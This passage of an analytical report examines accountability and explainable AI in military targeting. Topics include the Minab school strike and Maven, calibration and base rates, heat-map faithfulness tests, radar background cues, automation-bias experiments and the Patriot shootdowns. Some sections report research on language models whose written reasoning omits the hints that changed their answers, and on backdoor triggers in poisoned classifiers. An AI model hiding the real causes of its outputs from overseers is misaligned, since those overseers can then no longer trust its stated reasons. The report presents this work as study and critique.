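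The role of software is less clear. Staff entered the site, with its old classification, into Maven Smart System, a program from the company Palantir that combines more than 150 sources of data and helps commanders plan strikes. With Maven, staff did in minutes much of the work on target lists that had once taken hours. The officials said some personnel relied on it too heavily and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. It is not clear why they expected this. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data and that no evidence showed its software was at fault. The company has since added a function that rechecks the intelligence behind each target.

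These accounts support the claim that people trusted the software to catch an error that was already in the database years earlier. They do not show that software created the error. Soon after the strike, officials looked into whether AI had made the mistake and thought it unlikely, according to a *New York Times* report summarised by The Jerusalem Post. This is consistent with the later finding of over-reliance.

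A good log would show whether Maven recommended the school for the first day's strikes or only passed on a choice staff had made. It would also show whether the screen displayed the date of the last check, how long anyone looked at the entry, and whether the Anthropic chatbot that helped identify targets that day handled this one. None of these facts are public. A log stored on the missiles would have helped little, because they appear to have hit the location planners gave them. The useful records are in the planning software, which Directive 3000.09 may not cover.

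The military carried out only part of its standard review after the strike on the Iranian school, according to the Libertarian Institute's *CENTCOM 'Locked Down' Investigation Into Strikes on Iranian School* (2026), a summary of CNN's reporting by a site that opposes the war. That part checked only whether the missiles had hit and destroyed the intended target, so it could not reveal that the target was a school. CNN also found that the military had delayed the intelligence review, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*.

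### Whether records lead to accountability

The law of war is the first reason to keep records. Commanders can be criminally responsible for crimes by their subordinates if they knew, or had information that should have told them, and did nothing. They must also do what is feasible to verify that a target is military. Judging whether they met these obligations depends on what was on file, what the screen displayed and who looked at it. The Los Angeles Times reported that United Nations investigators had concluded that the United States "failed in its obligation to do everything feasible to verify" the Minab target. A log of each check would be the most direct evidence for or against that finding.

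Records also make it harder to shift blame. According to NDTV, the revised US targeting doctrine keeps commanders responsible for obeying the law of war whatever automated tool they use. In practice, a commander can still blame the software, the supplier can blame the data, and the analysts can blame the database. An article in The Cove, the Australian Army's site for professional discussion, describes an officer with 90 seconds to decide on a target that an ally's model has recommended with a confidence of 0.94. That is too little time to fully audit the recommendation. The article proposes that staff read out the score, the model's name and where its data came from, and that the commander acknowledge each one aloud. After the strike, the unit would file a record of the model, the confidence, the checks and any doubts about the training data. This takes seconds and needs no new technology,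 although a spoken routine can become a formality.

A detailed log can also mislead investigators about who was responsible. It records an operator's button press to the millisecond but may omit decisions that senior people made months earlier. Before the Minab strike, the Pentagon had cut Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one, and no such team reviewed the site. An investigator with only the software's log would see a hurried approval but not the staffing cuts.

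The main objection is that records stay with the organisation under investigation. In March 2026, Pete Hegseth made a promise about the Minab inquiry, "we'll get to the truth and we'll share it when we have it", according to Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school*. Egypt Independent reported that, according to members of Congress, the investigating officer submitted a first version in April and Central Command then kept it. In July, the Office of Senator Schiff (2026) sent a letter requesting the complete report for Congress and an unclassified version for the public. By October, officials planned to withhold the report until after the November elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. As of early December, no release was publicly known.

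The new targeting doctrine is unclassified, but the department has not released it. The department has also disclosed little about which weapons it has reviewed under Directive 3000.09, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). Outsiders therefore cannot compare what happened in a strike with what the rules required.

This objection is a strong argument against the claim that logging alone produces accountability, but it is not a reason to stop logging. Engineers inside the department need the records to fix the weapon, and a record that is kept can become public later, as the drone video from Kabul did in January 2022 after the *New York Times* sued for it.

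On the day of a strike, the command could also send the final 32-byte digest of the log's hash chain to a congressional committee or an inspector general outside the chain of command. The digest reveals nothing about the log's contents, but investigators could later use it to prove whether the log they received was the original. It would not force anyone to hand over the log. The House's annual defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the Minab report to the armed services committee within 30 days of completion, but the Pentagon decides when the report is complete, and in October it still described the investigation as ongoing.

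## What explanation methods can show about a model

The log of the bus strike contains the picture and the network's score of 0.93 for "tank", but not the reason for the score. Researchers have developed many methods, called explainable AI (XAI), for finding such reasons. *"Explanation" is Not a Technical Term* (2022) recommends choosing a method only after asking how someone will use the explanation and what that person already knows. In the munition's case, at least five people need an explanation.

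| Person | Task | Question | Most useful information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Debug the network | What raised the score for this picture? | Details of the network's internal numbers |
| Tester | Find false cues | Does the network respond to anything besides the vehicle? | Patterns across thousands of pictures |
| Commander | Set limits on use | Where and when will it probably be wrong? | Error rates by terrain, weather and viewing angle |
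| Operator | Approve or reject a target | Is this one a tank? | Separate evidence about this vehicle, within seconds |
| Investigator | Assign causes | Why did it attack this bus? | The archived picture and weights, to rerun with changes |

One method rarely serves all five. A developer could spend a week studying a display of the network's internal numbers, but the same display would be useless to an operator. *Explainable AI for Intelligence Augmentation in Multi-Domain Operations* (2019), which deals with military staffs, proposes packing several explanations into one file. One layer records what happened inside the model, and another adds a justification that a user can follow. Engineers have to link the two layers, because otherwise the justification may sound right even if it doesn't match what the network did.

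### Confidence scores and base rates

The simplest explanation of a label is the score that comes with it. The score gives no reason for the label, but it can help people decide which labels to check if it matches how often the network is right. A network is calibrated if, for example, 93% of the pictures that score 0.93 for "tank" show tanks. Engineers check this by grouping test pictures by score and counting how many in each group show tanks. If only 800 of 1,000 pictures that score about 0.93 show tanks, the network is overconfident. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo et al., 2017) found that such overconfidence was common, and that dividing the raw outputs by a single fitted number before turning them into scores removed most of the calibration error.

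That correction holds only for a similar mix of vehicles. Suppose engineers calibrated the network on pictures of which half showed tanks. A score of 0.93 then means odds of about 13.3 to 1 in favour of a tank. On a road where only 1 vehicle in 100 is a tank, the odds before anyone looks at the picture are 1 to 99, so the combined odds are

13.3 × (1 ÷ 99) ≈ 0.13

or a 12% chance that the vehicle is a tank, even if the vehicles look just as they did in the test pictures. The screen still displays 0.93.

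Alarms have the same problem. Suppose an air-defence radar is following 1,000 tracks (moving objects), of which 10 are hostile. A classifier catches 95% of the hostile tracks and falsely flags 5% of the rest. It raises about 9.5 correct alarms and 49.5 false ones, so the share of correct alarms is

9.5 ÷ (9.5 + 49.5) ≈ 16%

A supplier could truthfully call this classifier 95% accurate, even though about five out of six of its alarms are false. Catching every hostile track would raise the share of correct alarms only to 17%, whereas wrongly flagging 0.5% of non-hostile tracks instead of 5% would raise it to 66%. "About one alarm in six is right" would therefore be a more useful label on the screen than "95%". Calculating that figure requires someone to estimate how many hostile aircraft are in the area, and an enemy can change that number overnight.

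### Six ways to explain one picture

Suppose a developer takes the picture of the bus on the muddy road and wants to know why it scored 0.93.

She might start with a heat map, which colours the points in the picture that influenced the score. A basic heat map uses the same calculus as training to find how the score S changes with each number in the picture x:

E(x) = ∂S/∂x

In a saliency map, points with large values get bright colours. SmoothGrad averages these maps over noisy copies of the picture, and integrated gradients adds them up over a series of pictures that runs from blank to complete. Grad-CAM uses a late layer of the network and highlights smoother, coarser patches.

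On the bus picture, the developer might see a glow over the wheels and the road beneath them. The glow shows where the network responded, but not whether it responded to mud, to dark wheels that resemble tracks, or to something else there. A developer who already suspects the wheels will probably take the glow as confirmation. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025) finds no consensus on what heat maps are for and distinguishes the question "why this?" from "why this and not that?" A long, boxy body may raise the scores for both "tank" and "bus", so it helps answer the first question but not the second.

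Another method finds similar training examples. The developer runs the bus picture through the network, takes the numbers just before the final scores, and looks up the training pictures that produced the closest numbers. If the nearest six all show tanks on mud, she can quickly guess the false cue. A team from Rutgers University and GE Healthcare used a related method on chest scans. Their software picked the examples most likely to teach a radiologist why the algorithm had diagnosed a collapsed lung. The radiologists could predict the algorithm's answer better than they could diagnose the condition, according to *Explainable AI (XAI)*, Turek's slides for the Pentagon's DARPA. That skill is useful to anyone who must anticipate a model's mistakes. However, the viewer still has to guess what the examples have in common, and closeness does not prove that those pictures caused the score. A weapon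 that displayed examples would also need a library of training pictures, which its owners would not want an enemy to capture.

A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have produced another label, such as "without the barrel it would be a truck". The software searches for the smallest change δ for which

S_bus(x + δ) > S_tank(x + δ)

With no other restriction, the search usually finds faint speckles that no person would notice, much like an attacker's pattern. Developers therefore allow only realistic edits, often using a second network to generate the pictures. For the bus, the developer might see the same scene with a dry road and the label "bus". That is close to what she needs, but the second network may have changed the shadows along with the mud. Many different edits can change the same label, so an operator who reads that a tank would be labelled a truck without its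 barrel may wrongly conclude that the network labels a vehicle a tank only if it finds a barrel.

Explanations can also use concepts that people have named. In a method that Been Kim and colleagues published in 2018, the developer collects pictures with and without mud and finds the direction v that separates the two groups in the network's internal numbers a. She then computes

sensitivity = v · ∂S/∂a

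The method tests whether adding "mud" raises the network's score for "tank" in most pictures. The result is a short list such as "mud: strong, turret: weak", which a tester can understand without studying the network. But the method can only test concepts that someone thought of. If the developers never thought to test for mud, the list will contain turrets, tracks and barrels and look reassuring. The direction that represents "mud" inside the network may also mix concepts. If the muddy pictures were darker than the others, it may partly represent "dark".

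Some models are simple enough to read in full. A points system might add 3 points for a length under 11 metres, 4 for tracks and 5 for a gun, and label anything with at least 9 points a tank. A person can work out in advance how it will label any combination of these features. With a camera, though, a neural network normally has to detect the tracks and the gun. If the network has learned to treat mud as tracks and also mistakes a roof pipe for a gun, a muddy bus under 11 metres scores 12 points and is labelled a tank. Reading the points system would not reveal these errors, because they occur in the network before any points are added.

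Finally, a language model that accepts pictures can write a rationale, such as "The vehicle has tracks and a low turret, so it is probably a tank." The model generates this sentence like any other text, by repeatedly computing a likely next piece of a word, so the sentence need not describe the calculation that led to the label. Such rationales are the easiest explanations to read, but their fluency can mislead. They are more likely to appear in planning software, where the US military already uses chatbots, than in a munition's seeker.

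### Whether a heat map reflects the network

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects what caused the output. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) defines a faithful heat map strictly, as one that identifies every region that substantially influences the output and no others. Researchers have no correct map for a real network to use as a reference, so they test faithfulness indirectly.

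*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested heat maps for a trained network by replacing its weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output end. This erased everything the network had learned, so a map that depended on its learning should have changed completely. Maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM did change, but Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM produced almost the same maps as before. With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird in the picture stayed visible after several blocks of layers were randomised, although the signs of the values no longer matched those in the original map.

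In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on shuffled labels, so that the networks could only memorise the answers. Some heat maps still highlighted plausible parts of the picture. They also compared heat maps with the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines and uses no training data, and some looked strikingly similar. A heat map that neatly outlines a tank may therefore show only that the picture contains a tank-shaped object.

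Whether a method passes the test depends partly on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the test with pictures that contained two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backpropagation now passed, because it highlighted the right object and its map differed from that of a random network. Both studies still give good reason not to judge a heat map by eye.

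Deletion tests measure how much the score changes when testers remove the points that a heat map ranks highest. Suppose blanking out the top 10% of points lowers the score for "tank" from 0.93 to 0.30, while blanking out a random 10% lowers it only to 0.88. The map has apparently found points that affect the score. An insertion test starts from a blank picture and adds the highest-ranked points first. In both tests, the testers have to decide what to put in place of the missing points. A grey patch on a road is unlike anything in the training data, so the score may fall because the picture is strange. Sara Hooker and colleagues avoided this problem by retraining the network on the altered pictures, and several heat-map methods then did little better than random rankings. But retraining produces a different network from the one under test. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* adds that results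 depend on patch size and on which label's score the testers follow.

Developers can train a network so that its heat maps fall on the vehicle. *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (2026) warns in its title against treating better-placed maps as more faithful. An enemy can also alter a heat map by making changes to the picture that are too small for people to see. If a display reassures operators by highlighting the turret, the enemy could attack the heat map as well as the label.

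### Testing for false cues directly

A tester can check whether a model relies on false cues, without using a heat map, by removing the vehicle from the images. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, did this with radar images from MSTAR, a public set covering ten types of military vehicle that researchers have used for more than 25 years. A network trained on complete images recognised 99.1% of the test vehicles. Shaya then blanked out the central square, including the vehicle, in both the training and test images. A network trained on the remaining frame of background, 16 pixels wide, still named the right vehicle 73.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

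This shows that the background contains enough information to identify the vehicle, but not that a network trained on complete images uses it. Earlier studies that Shaya reviews come closer to showing that networks do use the background. In one, removing the background from the test images reduced a trained classifier's accuracy from 98% to 33%. Another used Grad-CAM and found that a network relied on background for six of the ten vehicle types.

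Shaya also used ATRNet-STAR, a newer dataset covering 40 types of civilian vehicle, to measure the effect of a change in scene. The networks were trained on two simple scenes and tested on three cluttered ones.

| What the network received in training and testing | Accuracy in the training scenes | Accuracy in new scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Complete image | 96.8% | 22.8% |
| Vehicle only | 94.7% | 30.8% |
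| Background only | 75.6% | 6.9% |

In new scenes, the network did better without the background, so the background had been misleading it. This is the muddy-tank problem in real radar data. Pretraining a network on about 180,000 radar images did not solve the problem. That network scored 79.2% on MSTAR images with the vehicle removed, which suggests that it was even better at exploiting the background.

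Even so, the vehicle-only network got more than two-thirds of the new scenes wrong, so removing one false cue is far from enough. In the same study, networks trained at one downward viewing angle were right 83–89% of the time at that angle, but averaged 58% at angles 15 degrees away, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45 degrees. A commander can use these figures to order searches from a suitable height and distance, but could not base that order on a heat map of a single vehicle.

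### Whether written reasons match their causes

To test whether a language model describes its reasoning faithfully, researchers usually ask it a multiple-choice question, then ask again with a hint, for example that an expert favours answer C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the switch, and a faithful account of its reasoning should mention the hint.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) ran this test on 12 models with publicly available weights, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. When a hint changed a model's answer, the model acknowledged the hint between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time, depending on the model. An earlier test found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. The exact percentages are uncertain because three ways of classifying the same responses gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

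Where the acknowledgement appears may matter more for military users. In a keyword search, Young found it in about 87.5% of the models' working notes but only 28.6% of their final answers, so an analyst who reads only the final answers would miss most of the acknowledgements. For example, an officer's note in the file might say that a blurred vehicle is "probably a tank". If a model then labels it a tank and describes tracks and a turret without mentioning the note, the analyst would believe that two sources agree, when the model may have copied the note.

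Planted hints are artificial, but *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found mismatches with ordinary prompts as well. Models that write out long reasoning before they answer did better, though not perfectly. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) distinguishes steps that people can read from steps that affect the answer, and cites evidence that models sometimes keep writing long after their answer is fixed. The review also notes that stated reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to solve the problem. A multi-step calculation of a drone's range may therefore deserve more trust than a one-line reason for a label.

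Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether explanations help someone predict what the model will do next. A model might decide from a patient's profile whether the patient has heart disease, and explain its answer. A second model then predicts the first one's answer for a slightly different patient, once without the explanation and once with it. If A is the share of correct predictions, the measure is

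gain = (A_with − A_without) ÷ (1 − A_without)

Raising A from 70% to 79%, for example, closes 9 of the 30 missing percentage points, a gain of 30%. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases on health, business and ethics, the gains ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations also helped more than those from other models that had given the same answer, even when the other models were stronger.

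Yet 5–15% of the explanations led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. In one driving dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let four men die, and its explanation cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes of the two groups, it chose to swerve and kill the men.

These results are compatible with the hint tests because Mayne and colleagues measured how useful explanations are on average, while a hint test concentrates on cases where something has steered the answer. In war, an enemy will try to create such cases, so a good average gives little protection. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) also notes that a language model can give different answers and explanations to the same question, so one run proves little. The models in both studies are older than today's best, but buyers can't simply look up figures for newer ones. According to *Transparency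 Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests.

### DARPA's explainable-AI programme

Much of this research grew out of a military programme. DARPA planned it in 2015 and ran it from 2017 to 2021, according to XAITK, a website for the programme's software. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, by Gunning and Aha, describes the programme's goal as helping end users understand, appropriately trust and manage AI systems. Some teams built explainable models and displays, others studied the psychology of explanation, and evaluators tested the results on data analysis and autonomous machines.

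Developers of explanation tools tried three approaches. They altered neural networks to make their internal features easier to explain, developed models with a readable structure, and fitted simple models to the behaviour of opaque ones. One tool compared the evidence behind a new label with the evidence in the training pictures and corrected some mistakes, which raised accuracy in telling similar types of aircraft apart from 87.5% to 88.9%. Another helped people find hidden triggers in poisoned classifiers, and as of September 2020 a person with the tool did better than automated systems alone. The work on triggers also showed that an approximate copy of a trigger could be enough to activate it, so someone other than the original attacker could exploit a poisoned classifier.

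The programme's studies involved about 12,700 participants, of whom 1,900 worked under supervision. Turek reports that people preferred systems with explanations, and that explanations helped most when the AI was wrong, but that the effort of interpreting them could make people perform worse. A preference for explanations is therefore poor evidence that they work. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025), which had Pentagon funding, found that few papers in the field test their explanations with people.

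### Readable models or tested black boxes

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that important decisions need models that people can read from the start, rather than opaque models explained afterward. A simplified explanation must be wrong somewhere, because one that matched the opaque model everywhere would be just as complicated. When a readable model makes a mistake, a person can find the rule responsible.

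*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) builds a new predictor from a model's explanations alone and measures how much accuracy is lost compared with the opaque model. The loss was small on the paper's datasets, which suggests that the explanations captured most of what the model did. However, the method adds up one curve for each input. This works for tables with columns such as age or speed, but it is less suited to images, where a single pixel means little by itself.

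The best choice therefore depends on the data. A radar track consists of a few quantities with clear meanings, such as speed, height and heading, so a programme should have to show that a readable classifier performs worse before it uses an opaque one. For camera images, nobody has a short, readable rule that separates tanks from buses under nets, smoke and mud, so following Rudin's advice would often mean doing without automated classification.

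Others think the demand for explanations is misplaced. Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, argues that explanations mainly help designers and troubleshooters, while soldiers need to predict when a weapon will work. A crew that knows a munition fails on muddy roads can avoid using it there without knowing why it fails. Explanations may even do harm by making an explainable system seem unlikely to make mistakes. Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, compares soldiers who use opaque AI with dog handlers, who rely on training and familiarity because they can't read the dog's mind.

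The comparison assumes that the system stays the same long enough for people to learn its behaviour. A handler may work with one dog for years, but a munition that gets new weights every month may acquire new weaknesses before its crew has learned the old ones. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, acknowledge that reviewers face a similar problem, since they may not finish examining a model before the next one replaces it.

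Test results are also less decisive than the argument requires. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) argues in response that a record of reliability settles whether to believe the system or the human expert only when one is demonstrably more reliable, and that such cases are rare and hard to establish. In the rainy season, the munition's 3,000 clean trials in the desert would not show whether to believe the network or a scout.

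*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) treats explanation as one way to control risk and diagnose failures. This use is easier to defend than the claim that an explanation makes a decision sound. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) warns that explanations can create an illusion of accountability. A plausible heat map in a strike file could easily do this, because the reviewer still would not know whether the network had responded to a vehicle's turret or the mud around it.

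Tested reliability should therefore determine whether a weapon is fit for use, and explanations should help testers decide what to test. If a heat map highlights the road, or the nearest training pictures all show mud, a tester can photograph buses on muddy roads and count the model's errors. If the explanation turns out to be wrong, the tester has lost only a few days. An operator who relies on the same heat map during an attack cannot run that test first.

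## What operators can use under time pressure

How much an explanation can help an operator depends on how long the operator has to read it. Suppose a ship's radar detects a missile 6 kilometres away, flying towards the ship at 300 metres a second. It will arrive in 20 seconds. The defence system takes 5 seconds to establish a reliable track, and an interceptor takes 7 seconds to reach the missile, which leaves

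6,000 ÷ 300 − 5 − 7 = 8 seconds

for a decision. The screen might display this explanation: "Hostile missile, confidence 0.93. Reasons: speed 300 metres per second, low altitude, heading for ship, no reply to identification query. Closest alternative: friendly aircraft, 0.04." Those 25 words take about 6 seconds to read. The operator then has 2 seconds to compare them with the radar picture and press a button.

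The crew has the full 8 seconds only if it lets the interceptor meet the missile just as it reaches the ship. To destroy the missile a kilometre away, the crew must fire 3.3 seconds sooner, which leaves 4.7 seconds, less than the reading time. A missile flying at 600 metres a second would arrive before the system could track and intercept it, so the crew would have no time to decide. If ten of the slower missiles arrive together, a single operator has 0.8 seconds for each. A radar that detects them at 12 kilometres raises this to only 2.8 seconds.

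In an attack like that, the crew makes its real decision earlier, when it switches the system to automatic. The most useful explanation is one that the crew receives before then and that covers the conditions that lead to errors in automatic mode.

### Planned strikes

Staff who plan a strike on a building may have hours or days to read a full explanation and look for other evidence, but a large number of targets can use up that time. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes how 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using the Maven planning software, performed about as well as a targeting cell that needed more than 2,000 support staff in the 2003 Iraq war.

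If each group works a 12-hour shift and has 1,000 targets to process, roughly the number that a chatbot helped identify on the first day of the war with Iran, the larger group has 24 hours of staff time for each target and the smaller one has about 14 minutes. The example mixes figures from different operations, so it only illustrates the scale of the change. Good software can make those 14 minutes far more productive, but the smaller group still has far fewer people to notice that a building on the list is now a school.

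On 25 June 2026 the Pentagon announced AI tools to further "compress the time it takes to turn intelligence into informed options", according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon sees broader role for AI in setting military targets*. Commanders could use the time saved to check each target more carefully, but in a war they will often be more tempted to attack additional targets.

### The dispute over target checks in Gaza

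The best-known claim that the volume of targets has reduced human checks to seconds concerns Lavender, an Israeli system that helped identify suspected militants in Gaza. In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 published an investigation based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. Some said that early in the war they spent about 20 seconds on each person Lavender marked, mainly to confirm that the target was a man, and that the army knew that about 10% of the marks were wrong. If officers checked only that the target was a man, they could catch only the errors in which the person was a woman or a child.

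The Israeli military rejected this account. It said it did not use an AI system to identify terrorists or predict whether someone was one, and described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It also said its rules required analysts to examine each target independently and verify that an attack would be lawful.

Kahn and colleagues consider the reports of seconds-long decisions "likely incorrect". Relying on a December 2024 *Washington Post* article, they attribute how the army used Lavender to the confidence levels its commanders accepted. They mention this only in a footnote and say the controversy is outside their paper's scope.

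The public evidence does not show which description is right. A rule requiring an independent examination does not show how long analysts spent on it, and a few officers' accounts do not show what the whole army did. Twenty seconds might also have been a final look after other people had worked on the target for hours. Time-stamped records of each check would resolve this, but the military has not published any. Even if Kahn and colleagues are correct, commanders may still have accepted too much risk, because a slow and careful check against a low standard of evidence also approves weak targets.

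### Experiments on advice and error

Researchers distinguish two ways people misuse a machine's advice. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking, even when other evidence contradicts it. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject good advice because it comes from a machine.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) tested automation bias in participants who played the operator of an armed drone. In each of 12 rounds, they saw eight aerial pictures for 0.65 seconds each, every one marked with a symbol for enemies or for civilian allies. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to recall which symbol it had carried. After they answered, a robot gave its advice, and they could change their answer before choosing whether to fire a missile. The robot told them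 that it could make mistakes, but they did not know that its advice was random.

In the first experiment, 135 undergraduates reversed their identification in 58.3% of the cases where the robot disagreed. In the second, 423 people online did so in 67.3%. The undergraduates' accuracy fell from 72.1% on their first answers to 53.8% after the robot disagreed, and the online group's fell from 65.0% to 41.3%. A humanlike appearance made little difference, since a plain machine that displayed its opinion in a text box still caused reversals in 65.1% of cases.

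These participants had no time limit for their decisions. They also had nothing to check the advice against, because the symbol was no longer visible and nobody had told them whether their earlier answers were right. Those who yielded to the advice had been less confident to begin with. Listening to a second opinion when unsure is reasonable, so the experiment mainly shows how readily people assume that a machine's opinion is worth having.

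*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) tested the effect of time pressure. In the second experiment, 316 online participants spent 20 minutes choosing medicines for imaginary aliens by applying written rules to lists of symptoms. About half saw a timer with a recommended limit of 60 seconds per puzzle. The AI gave a recommendation and a one-line reason. The best medicine scored 1 point, and a correct but inferior one scored half a point. The AI's recommendations averaged 0.70 points.

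| Help from the AI | Average score, without and with time pressure | Seconds per puzzle | Share of wrong or inferior advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66, 0.51 | 86, 44 | – |
| Advice shown with the puzzle | 0.77, 0.74 | 76, 41 | 41%, 59% |
| Advice shown after a first answer | 0.79, 0.76 | 79, 55 | 36%, 44% |

Time pressure made people much more likely to follow poor advice shown at the start. It also made the advice more valuable, because hurried people without help did far worse. Removing the AI to prevent automation bias could therefore increase errors. Asking people for an initial answer before showing the advice reduced overreliance but added 14 seconds per puzzle, more than the whole decision time in the missile example.

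An earlier experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, in which 159 people alternated between timed and untimed blocks, found no significant increase in overreliance. People who had worked with the timer kept hurrying after it was removed. In the second experiment, only the half who relied less on the AI did better than both the AI alone and people without it. Participants' behaviour in the first ten minutes predicted their behaviour in the next ten, while personality questionnaires predicted it only weakly. An armed service could therefore learn more from watching operators in a simulator than from asking about their attitudes.

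Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, used a more military task with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had 10 or 7 seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received a suggestion from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answer after AI advice about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with a little more and 16% for those with the most. This suggests that a short introductory course could make operators trust AI too much. But the researchers did not assign people to different levels of knowledge, and they counted every changed answer, whether the advice was right or wrong.

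### Results with military cadets

Kahn and colleagues repeated the aircraft task in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where a careful participant could confirm the right answer from the picture, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. These are percentages of all these trials, including those where the advice was correct. When the researchers analysed only the trials with wrong advice and adjusted for other differences, they estimated rates of 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public.

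The cadets rejected correct advice about as often as the public did, in 44.4% of trials compared with 45.1%. Some of them may have been confident in their own answer, so the figure does not prove that they distrusted the AI. But it shows that training against automation bias would address only part of the problem. Kahn and colleagues give the 1988 shooting down of Iran Air Flight 655, which killed all 290 people on board, as an example of the opposite error to automation bias. The combat system of the American cruiser USS Vincennes had correct data on the airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, believed that a fighter was attacking.

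These results differ greatly from Holbrook and colleagues', probably more because of the evidence participants had than because of their profession. Even the civilians in the aircraft task rarely followed bad advice, and they could compare the picture with a guide, while the drone participants had only a fading memory of what they had seen. This supports giving weapon operators a separate source of evidence, which also determines whether their approval counts as a safeguard under MIL-STD-882E.

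In a smaller field study of moral judgment, *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 US military cadets worked for three months in a command simulation with either a robot or a human adviser. They then faced a written dilemma in which saving more soldiers meant sacrificing more civilians. After their adviser recommended minimising total deaths, 48.8% of those with a robot and 47.6% of those with a human changed their answer. When the adviser then recommended protecting civilians, 28 of the 30 who had changed their answer changed it again.

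The similar results for robots and humans suggest that some automation bias is ordinary deference to a colleague. However, the groups were small, and every cadet received advice, so the study could not measure how many would have changed their minds simply because they were asked again. Every cadet also received the advice in the same order.

### Whether people and AI do better together

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined the results of more than 100 experiments from many fields. On average, people working with AI did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two working alone. The combination did better than either alone when the people were better than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

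*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a later study by the same researchers, automates the search and analysis. It covers 420 papers on generative AI, nearly all of them different from the first set. People with AI outperformed people without it by 0.53 standard deviations, but across 171 comparisons they again did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone, this time by 0.35. Gains over unaided people were larger in studies that offered explanations, but those studies may have differed in other ways too, so this does not prove that the explanations caused the larger gains. The analysis also leaves out simple classifiers and rule-based aids, which are closer to the software in many weapons, and it mixes measures of speed, accuracy and creative quality.

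These averages suggest that trials evaluating an operator's role should compare crews without AI, crews with AI, and the software alone. Without the software-only group, a trial may show a large benefit from AI without revealing that crews wrongly override the software more often than they correct it. The results would not settle whether to remove the operator, because an operator who causes many missed targets but prevents a few wrongful attacks may still be worth having.

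None of these experiments closely resembles combat. Students and online workers face no danger, are rested, receive no orders from a superior and lose nothing if they are wrong. Cadets have more relevant training, but few have run an air-defence console for months. The error rate is also unrealistic. In the aircraft task the advice was wrong about half the time, so participants had good reason to stay alert. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review in which people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. Even better-trained operators could therefore be less vigilant than the cadets if their weapon is right 999 times in 1,000.

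### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot air-defence system provides evidence from real operators. It can fire at aircraft and missiles in a semi-automatic mode, in which the crew orders each launch, or an automatic mode, in which the crew's main control is to stop a launch. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado on 23 March and an American F/A-18 on 2 April, killing three airmen. Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths* reports that in a third incident, a battery mistakenly tracked an American fighter, whose pilot attacked the battery's radar.

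The Patriot software that misidentified the Tornado used written rules and no neural network, and the British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry could explain what had happened. Patriot's criteria for recognising an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, were very broad, and the Tornado's flight path met them. The aircraft did not answer the battery's electronic identification query. The Patriot crew saw a symbol for a missile coming straight at them and had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

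A minute is enough to read a good deal of explanation, but the crew had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training focused on generic threats and included little on the specific threats in Iraq or on recognising false alarms. The battery was also still waiting for its own communications equipment, so its picture of nearby air traffic was poorer than it should have been. The board found that if the crew had waited, the Tornado's changing course would probably have led Patriot to reclassify it.

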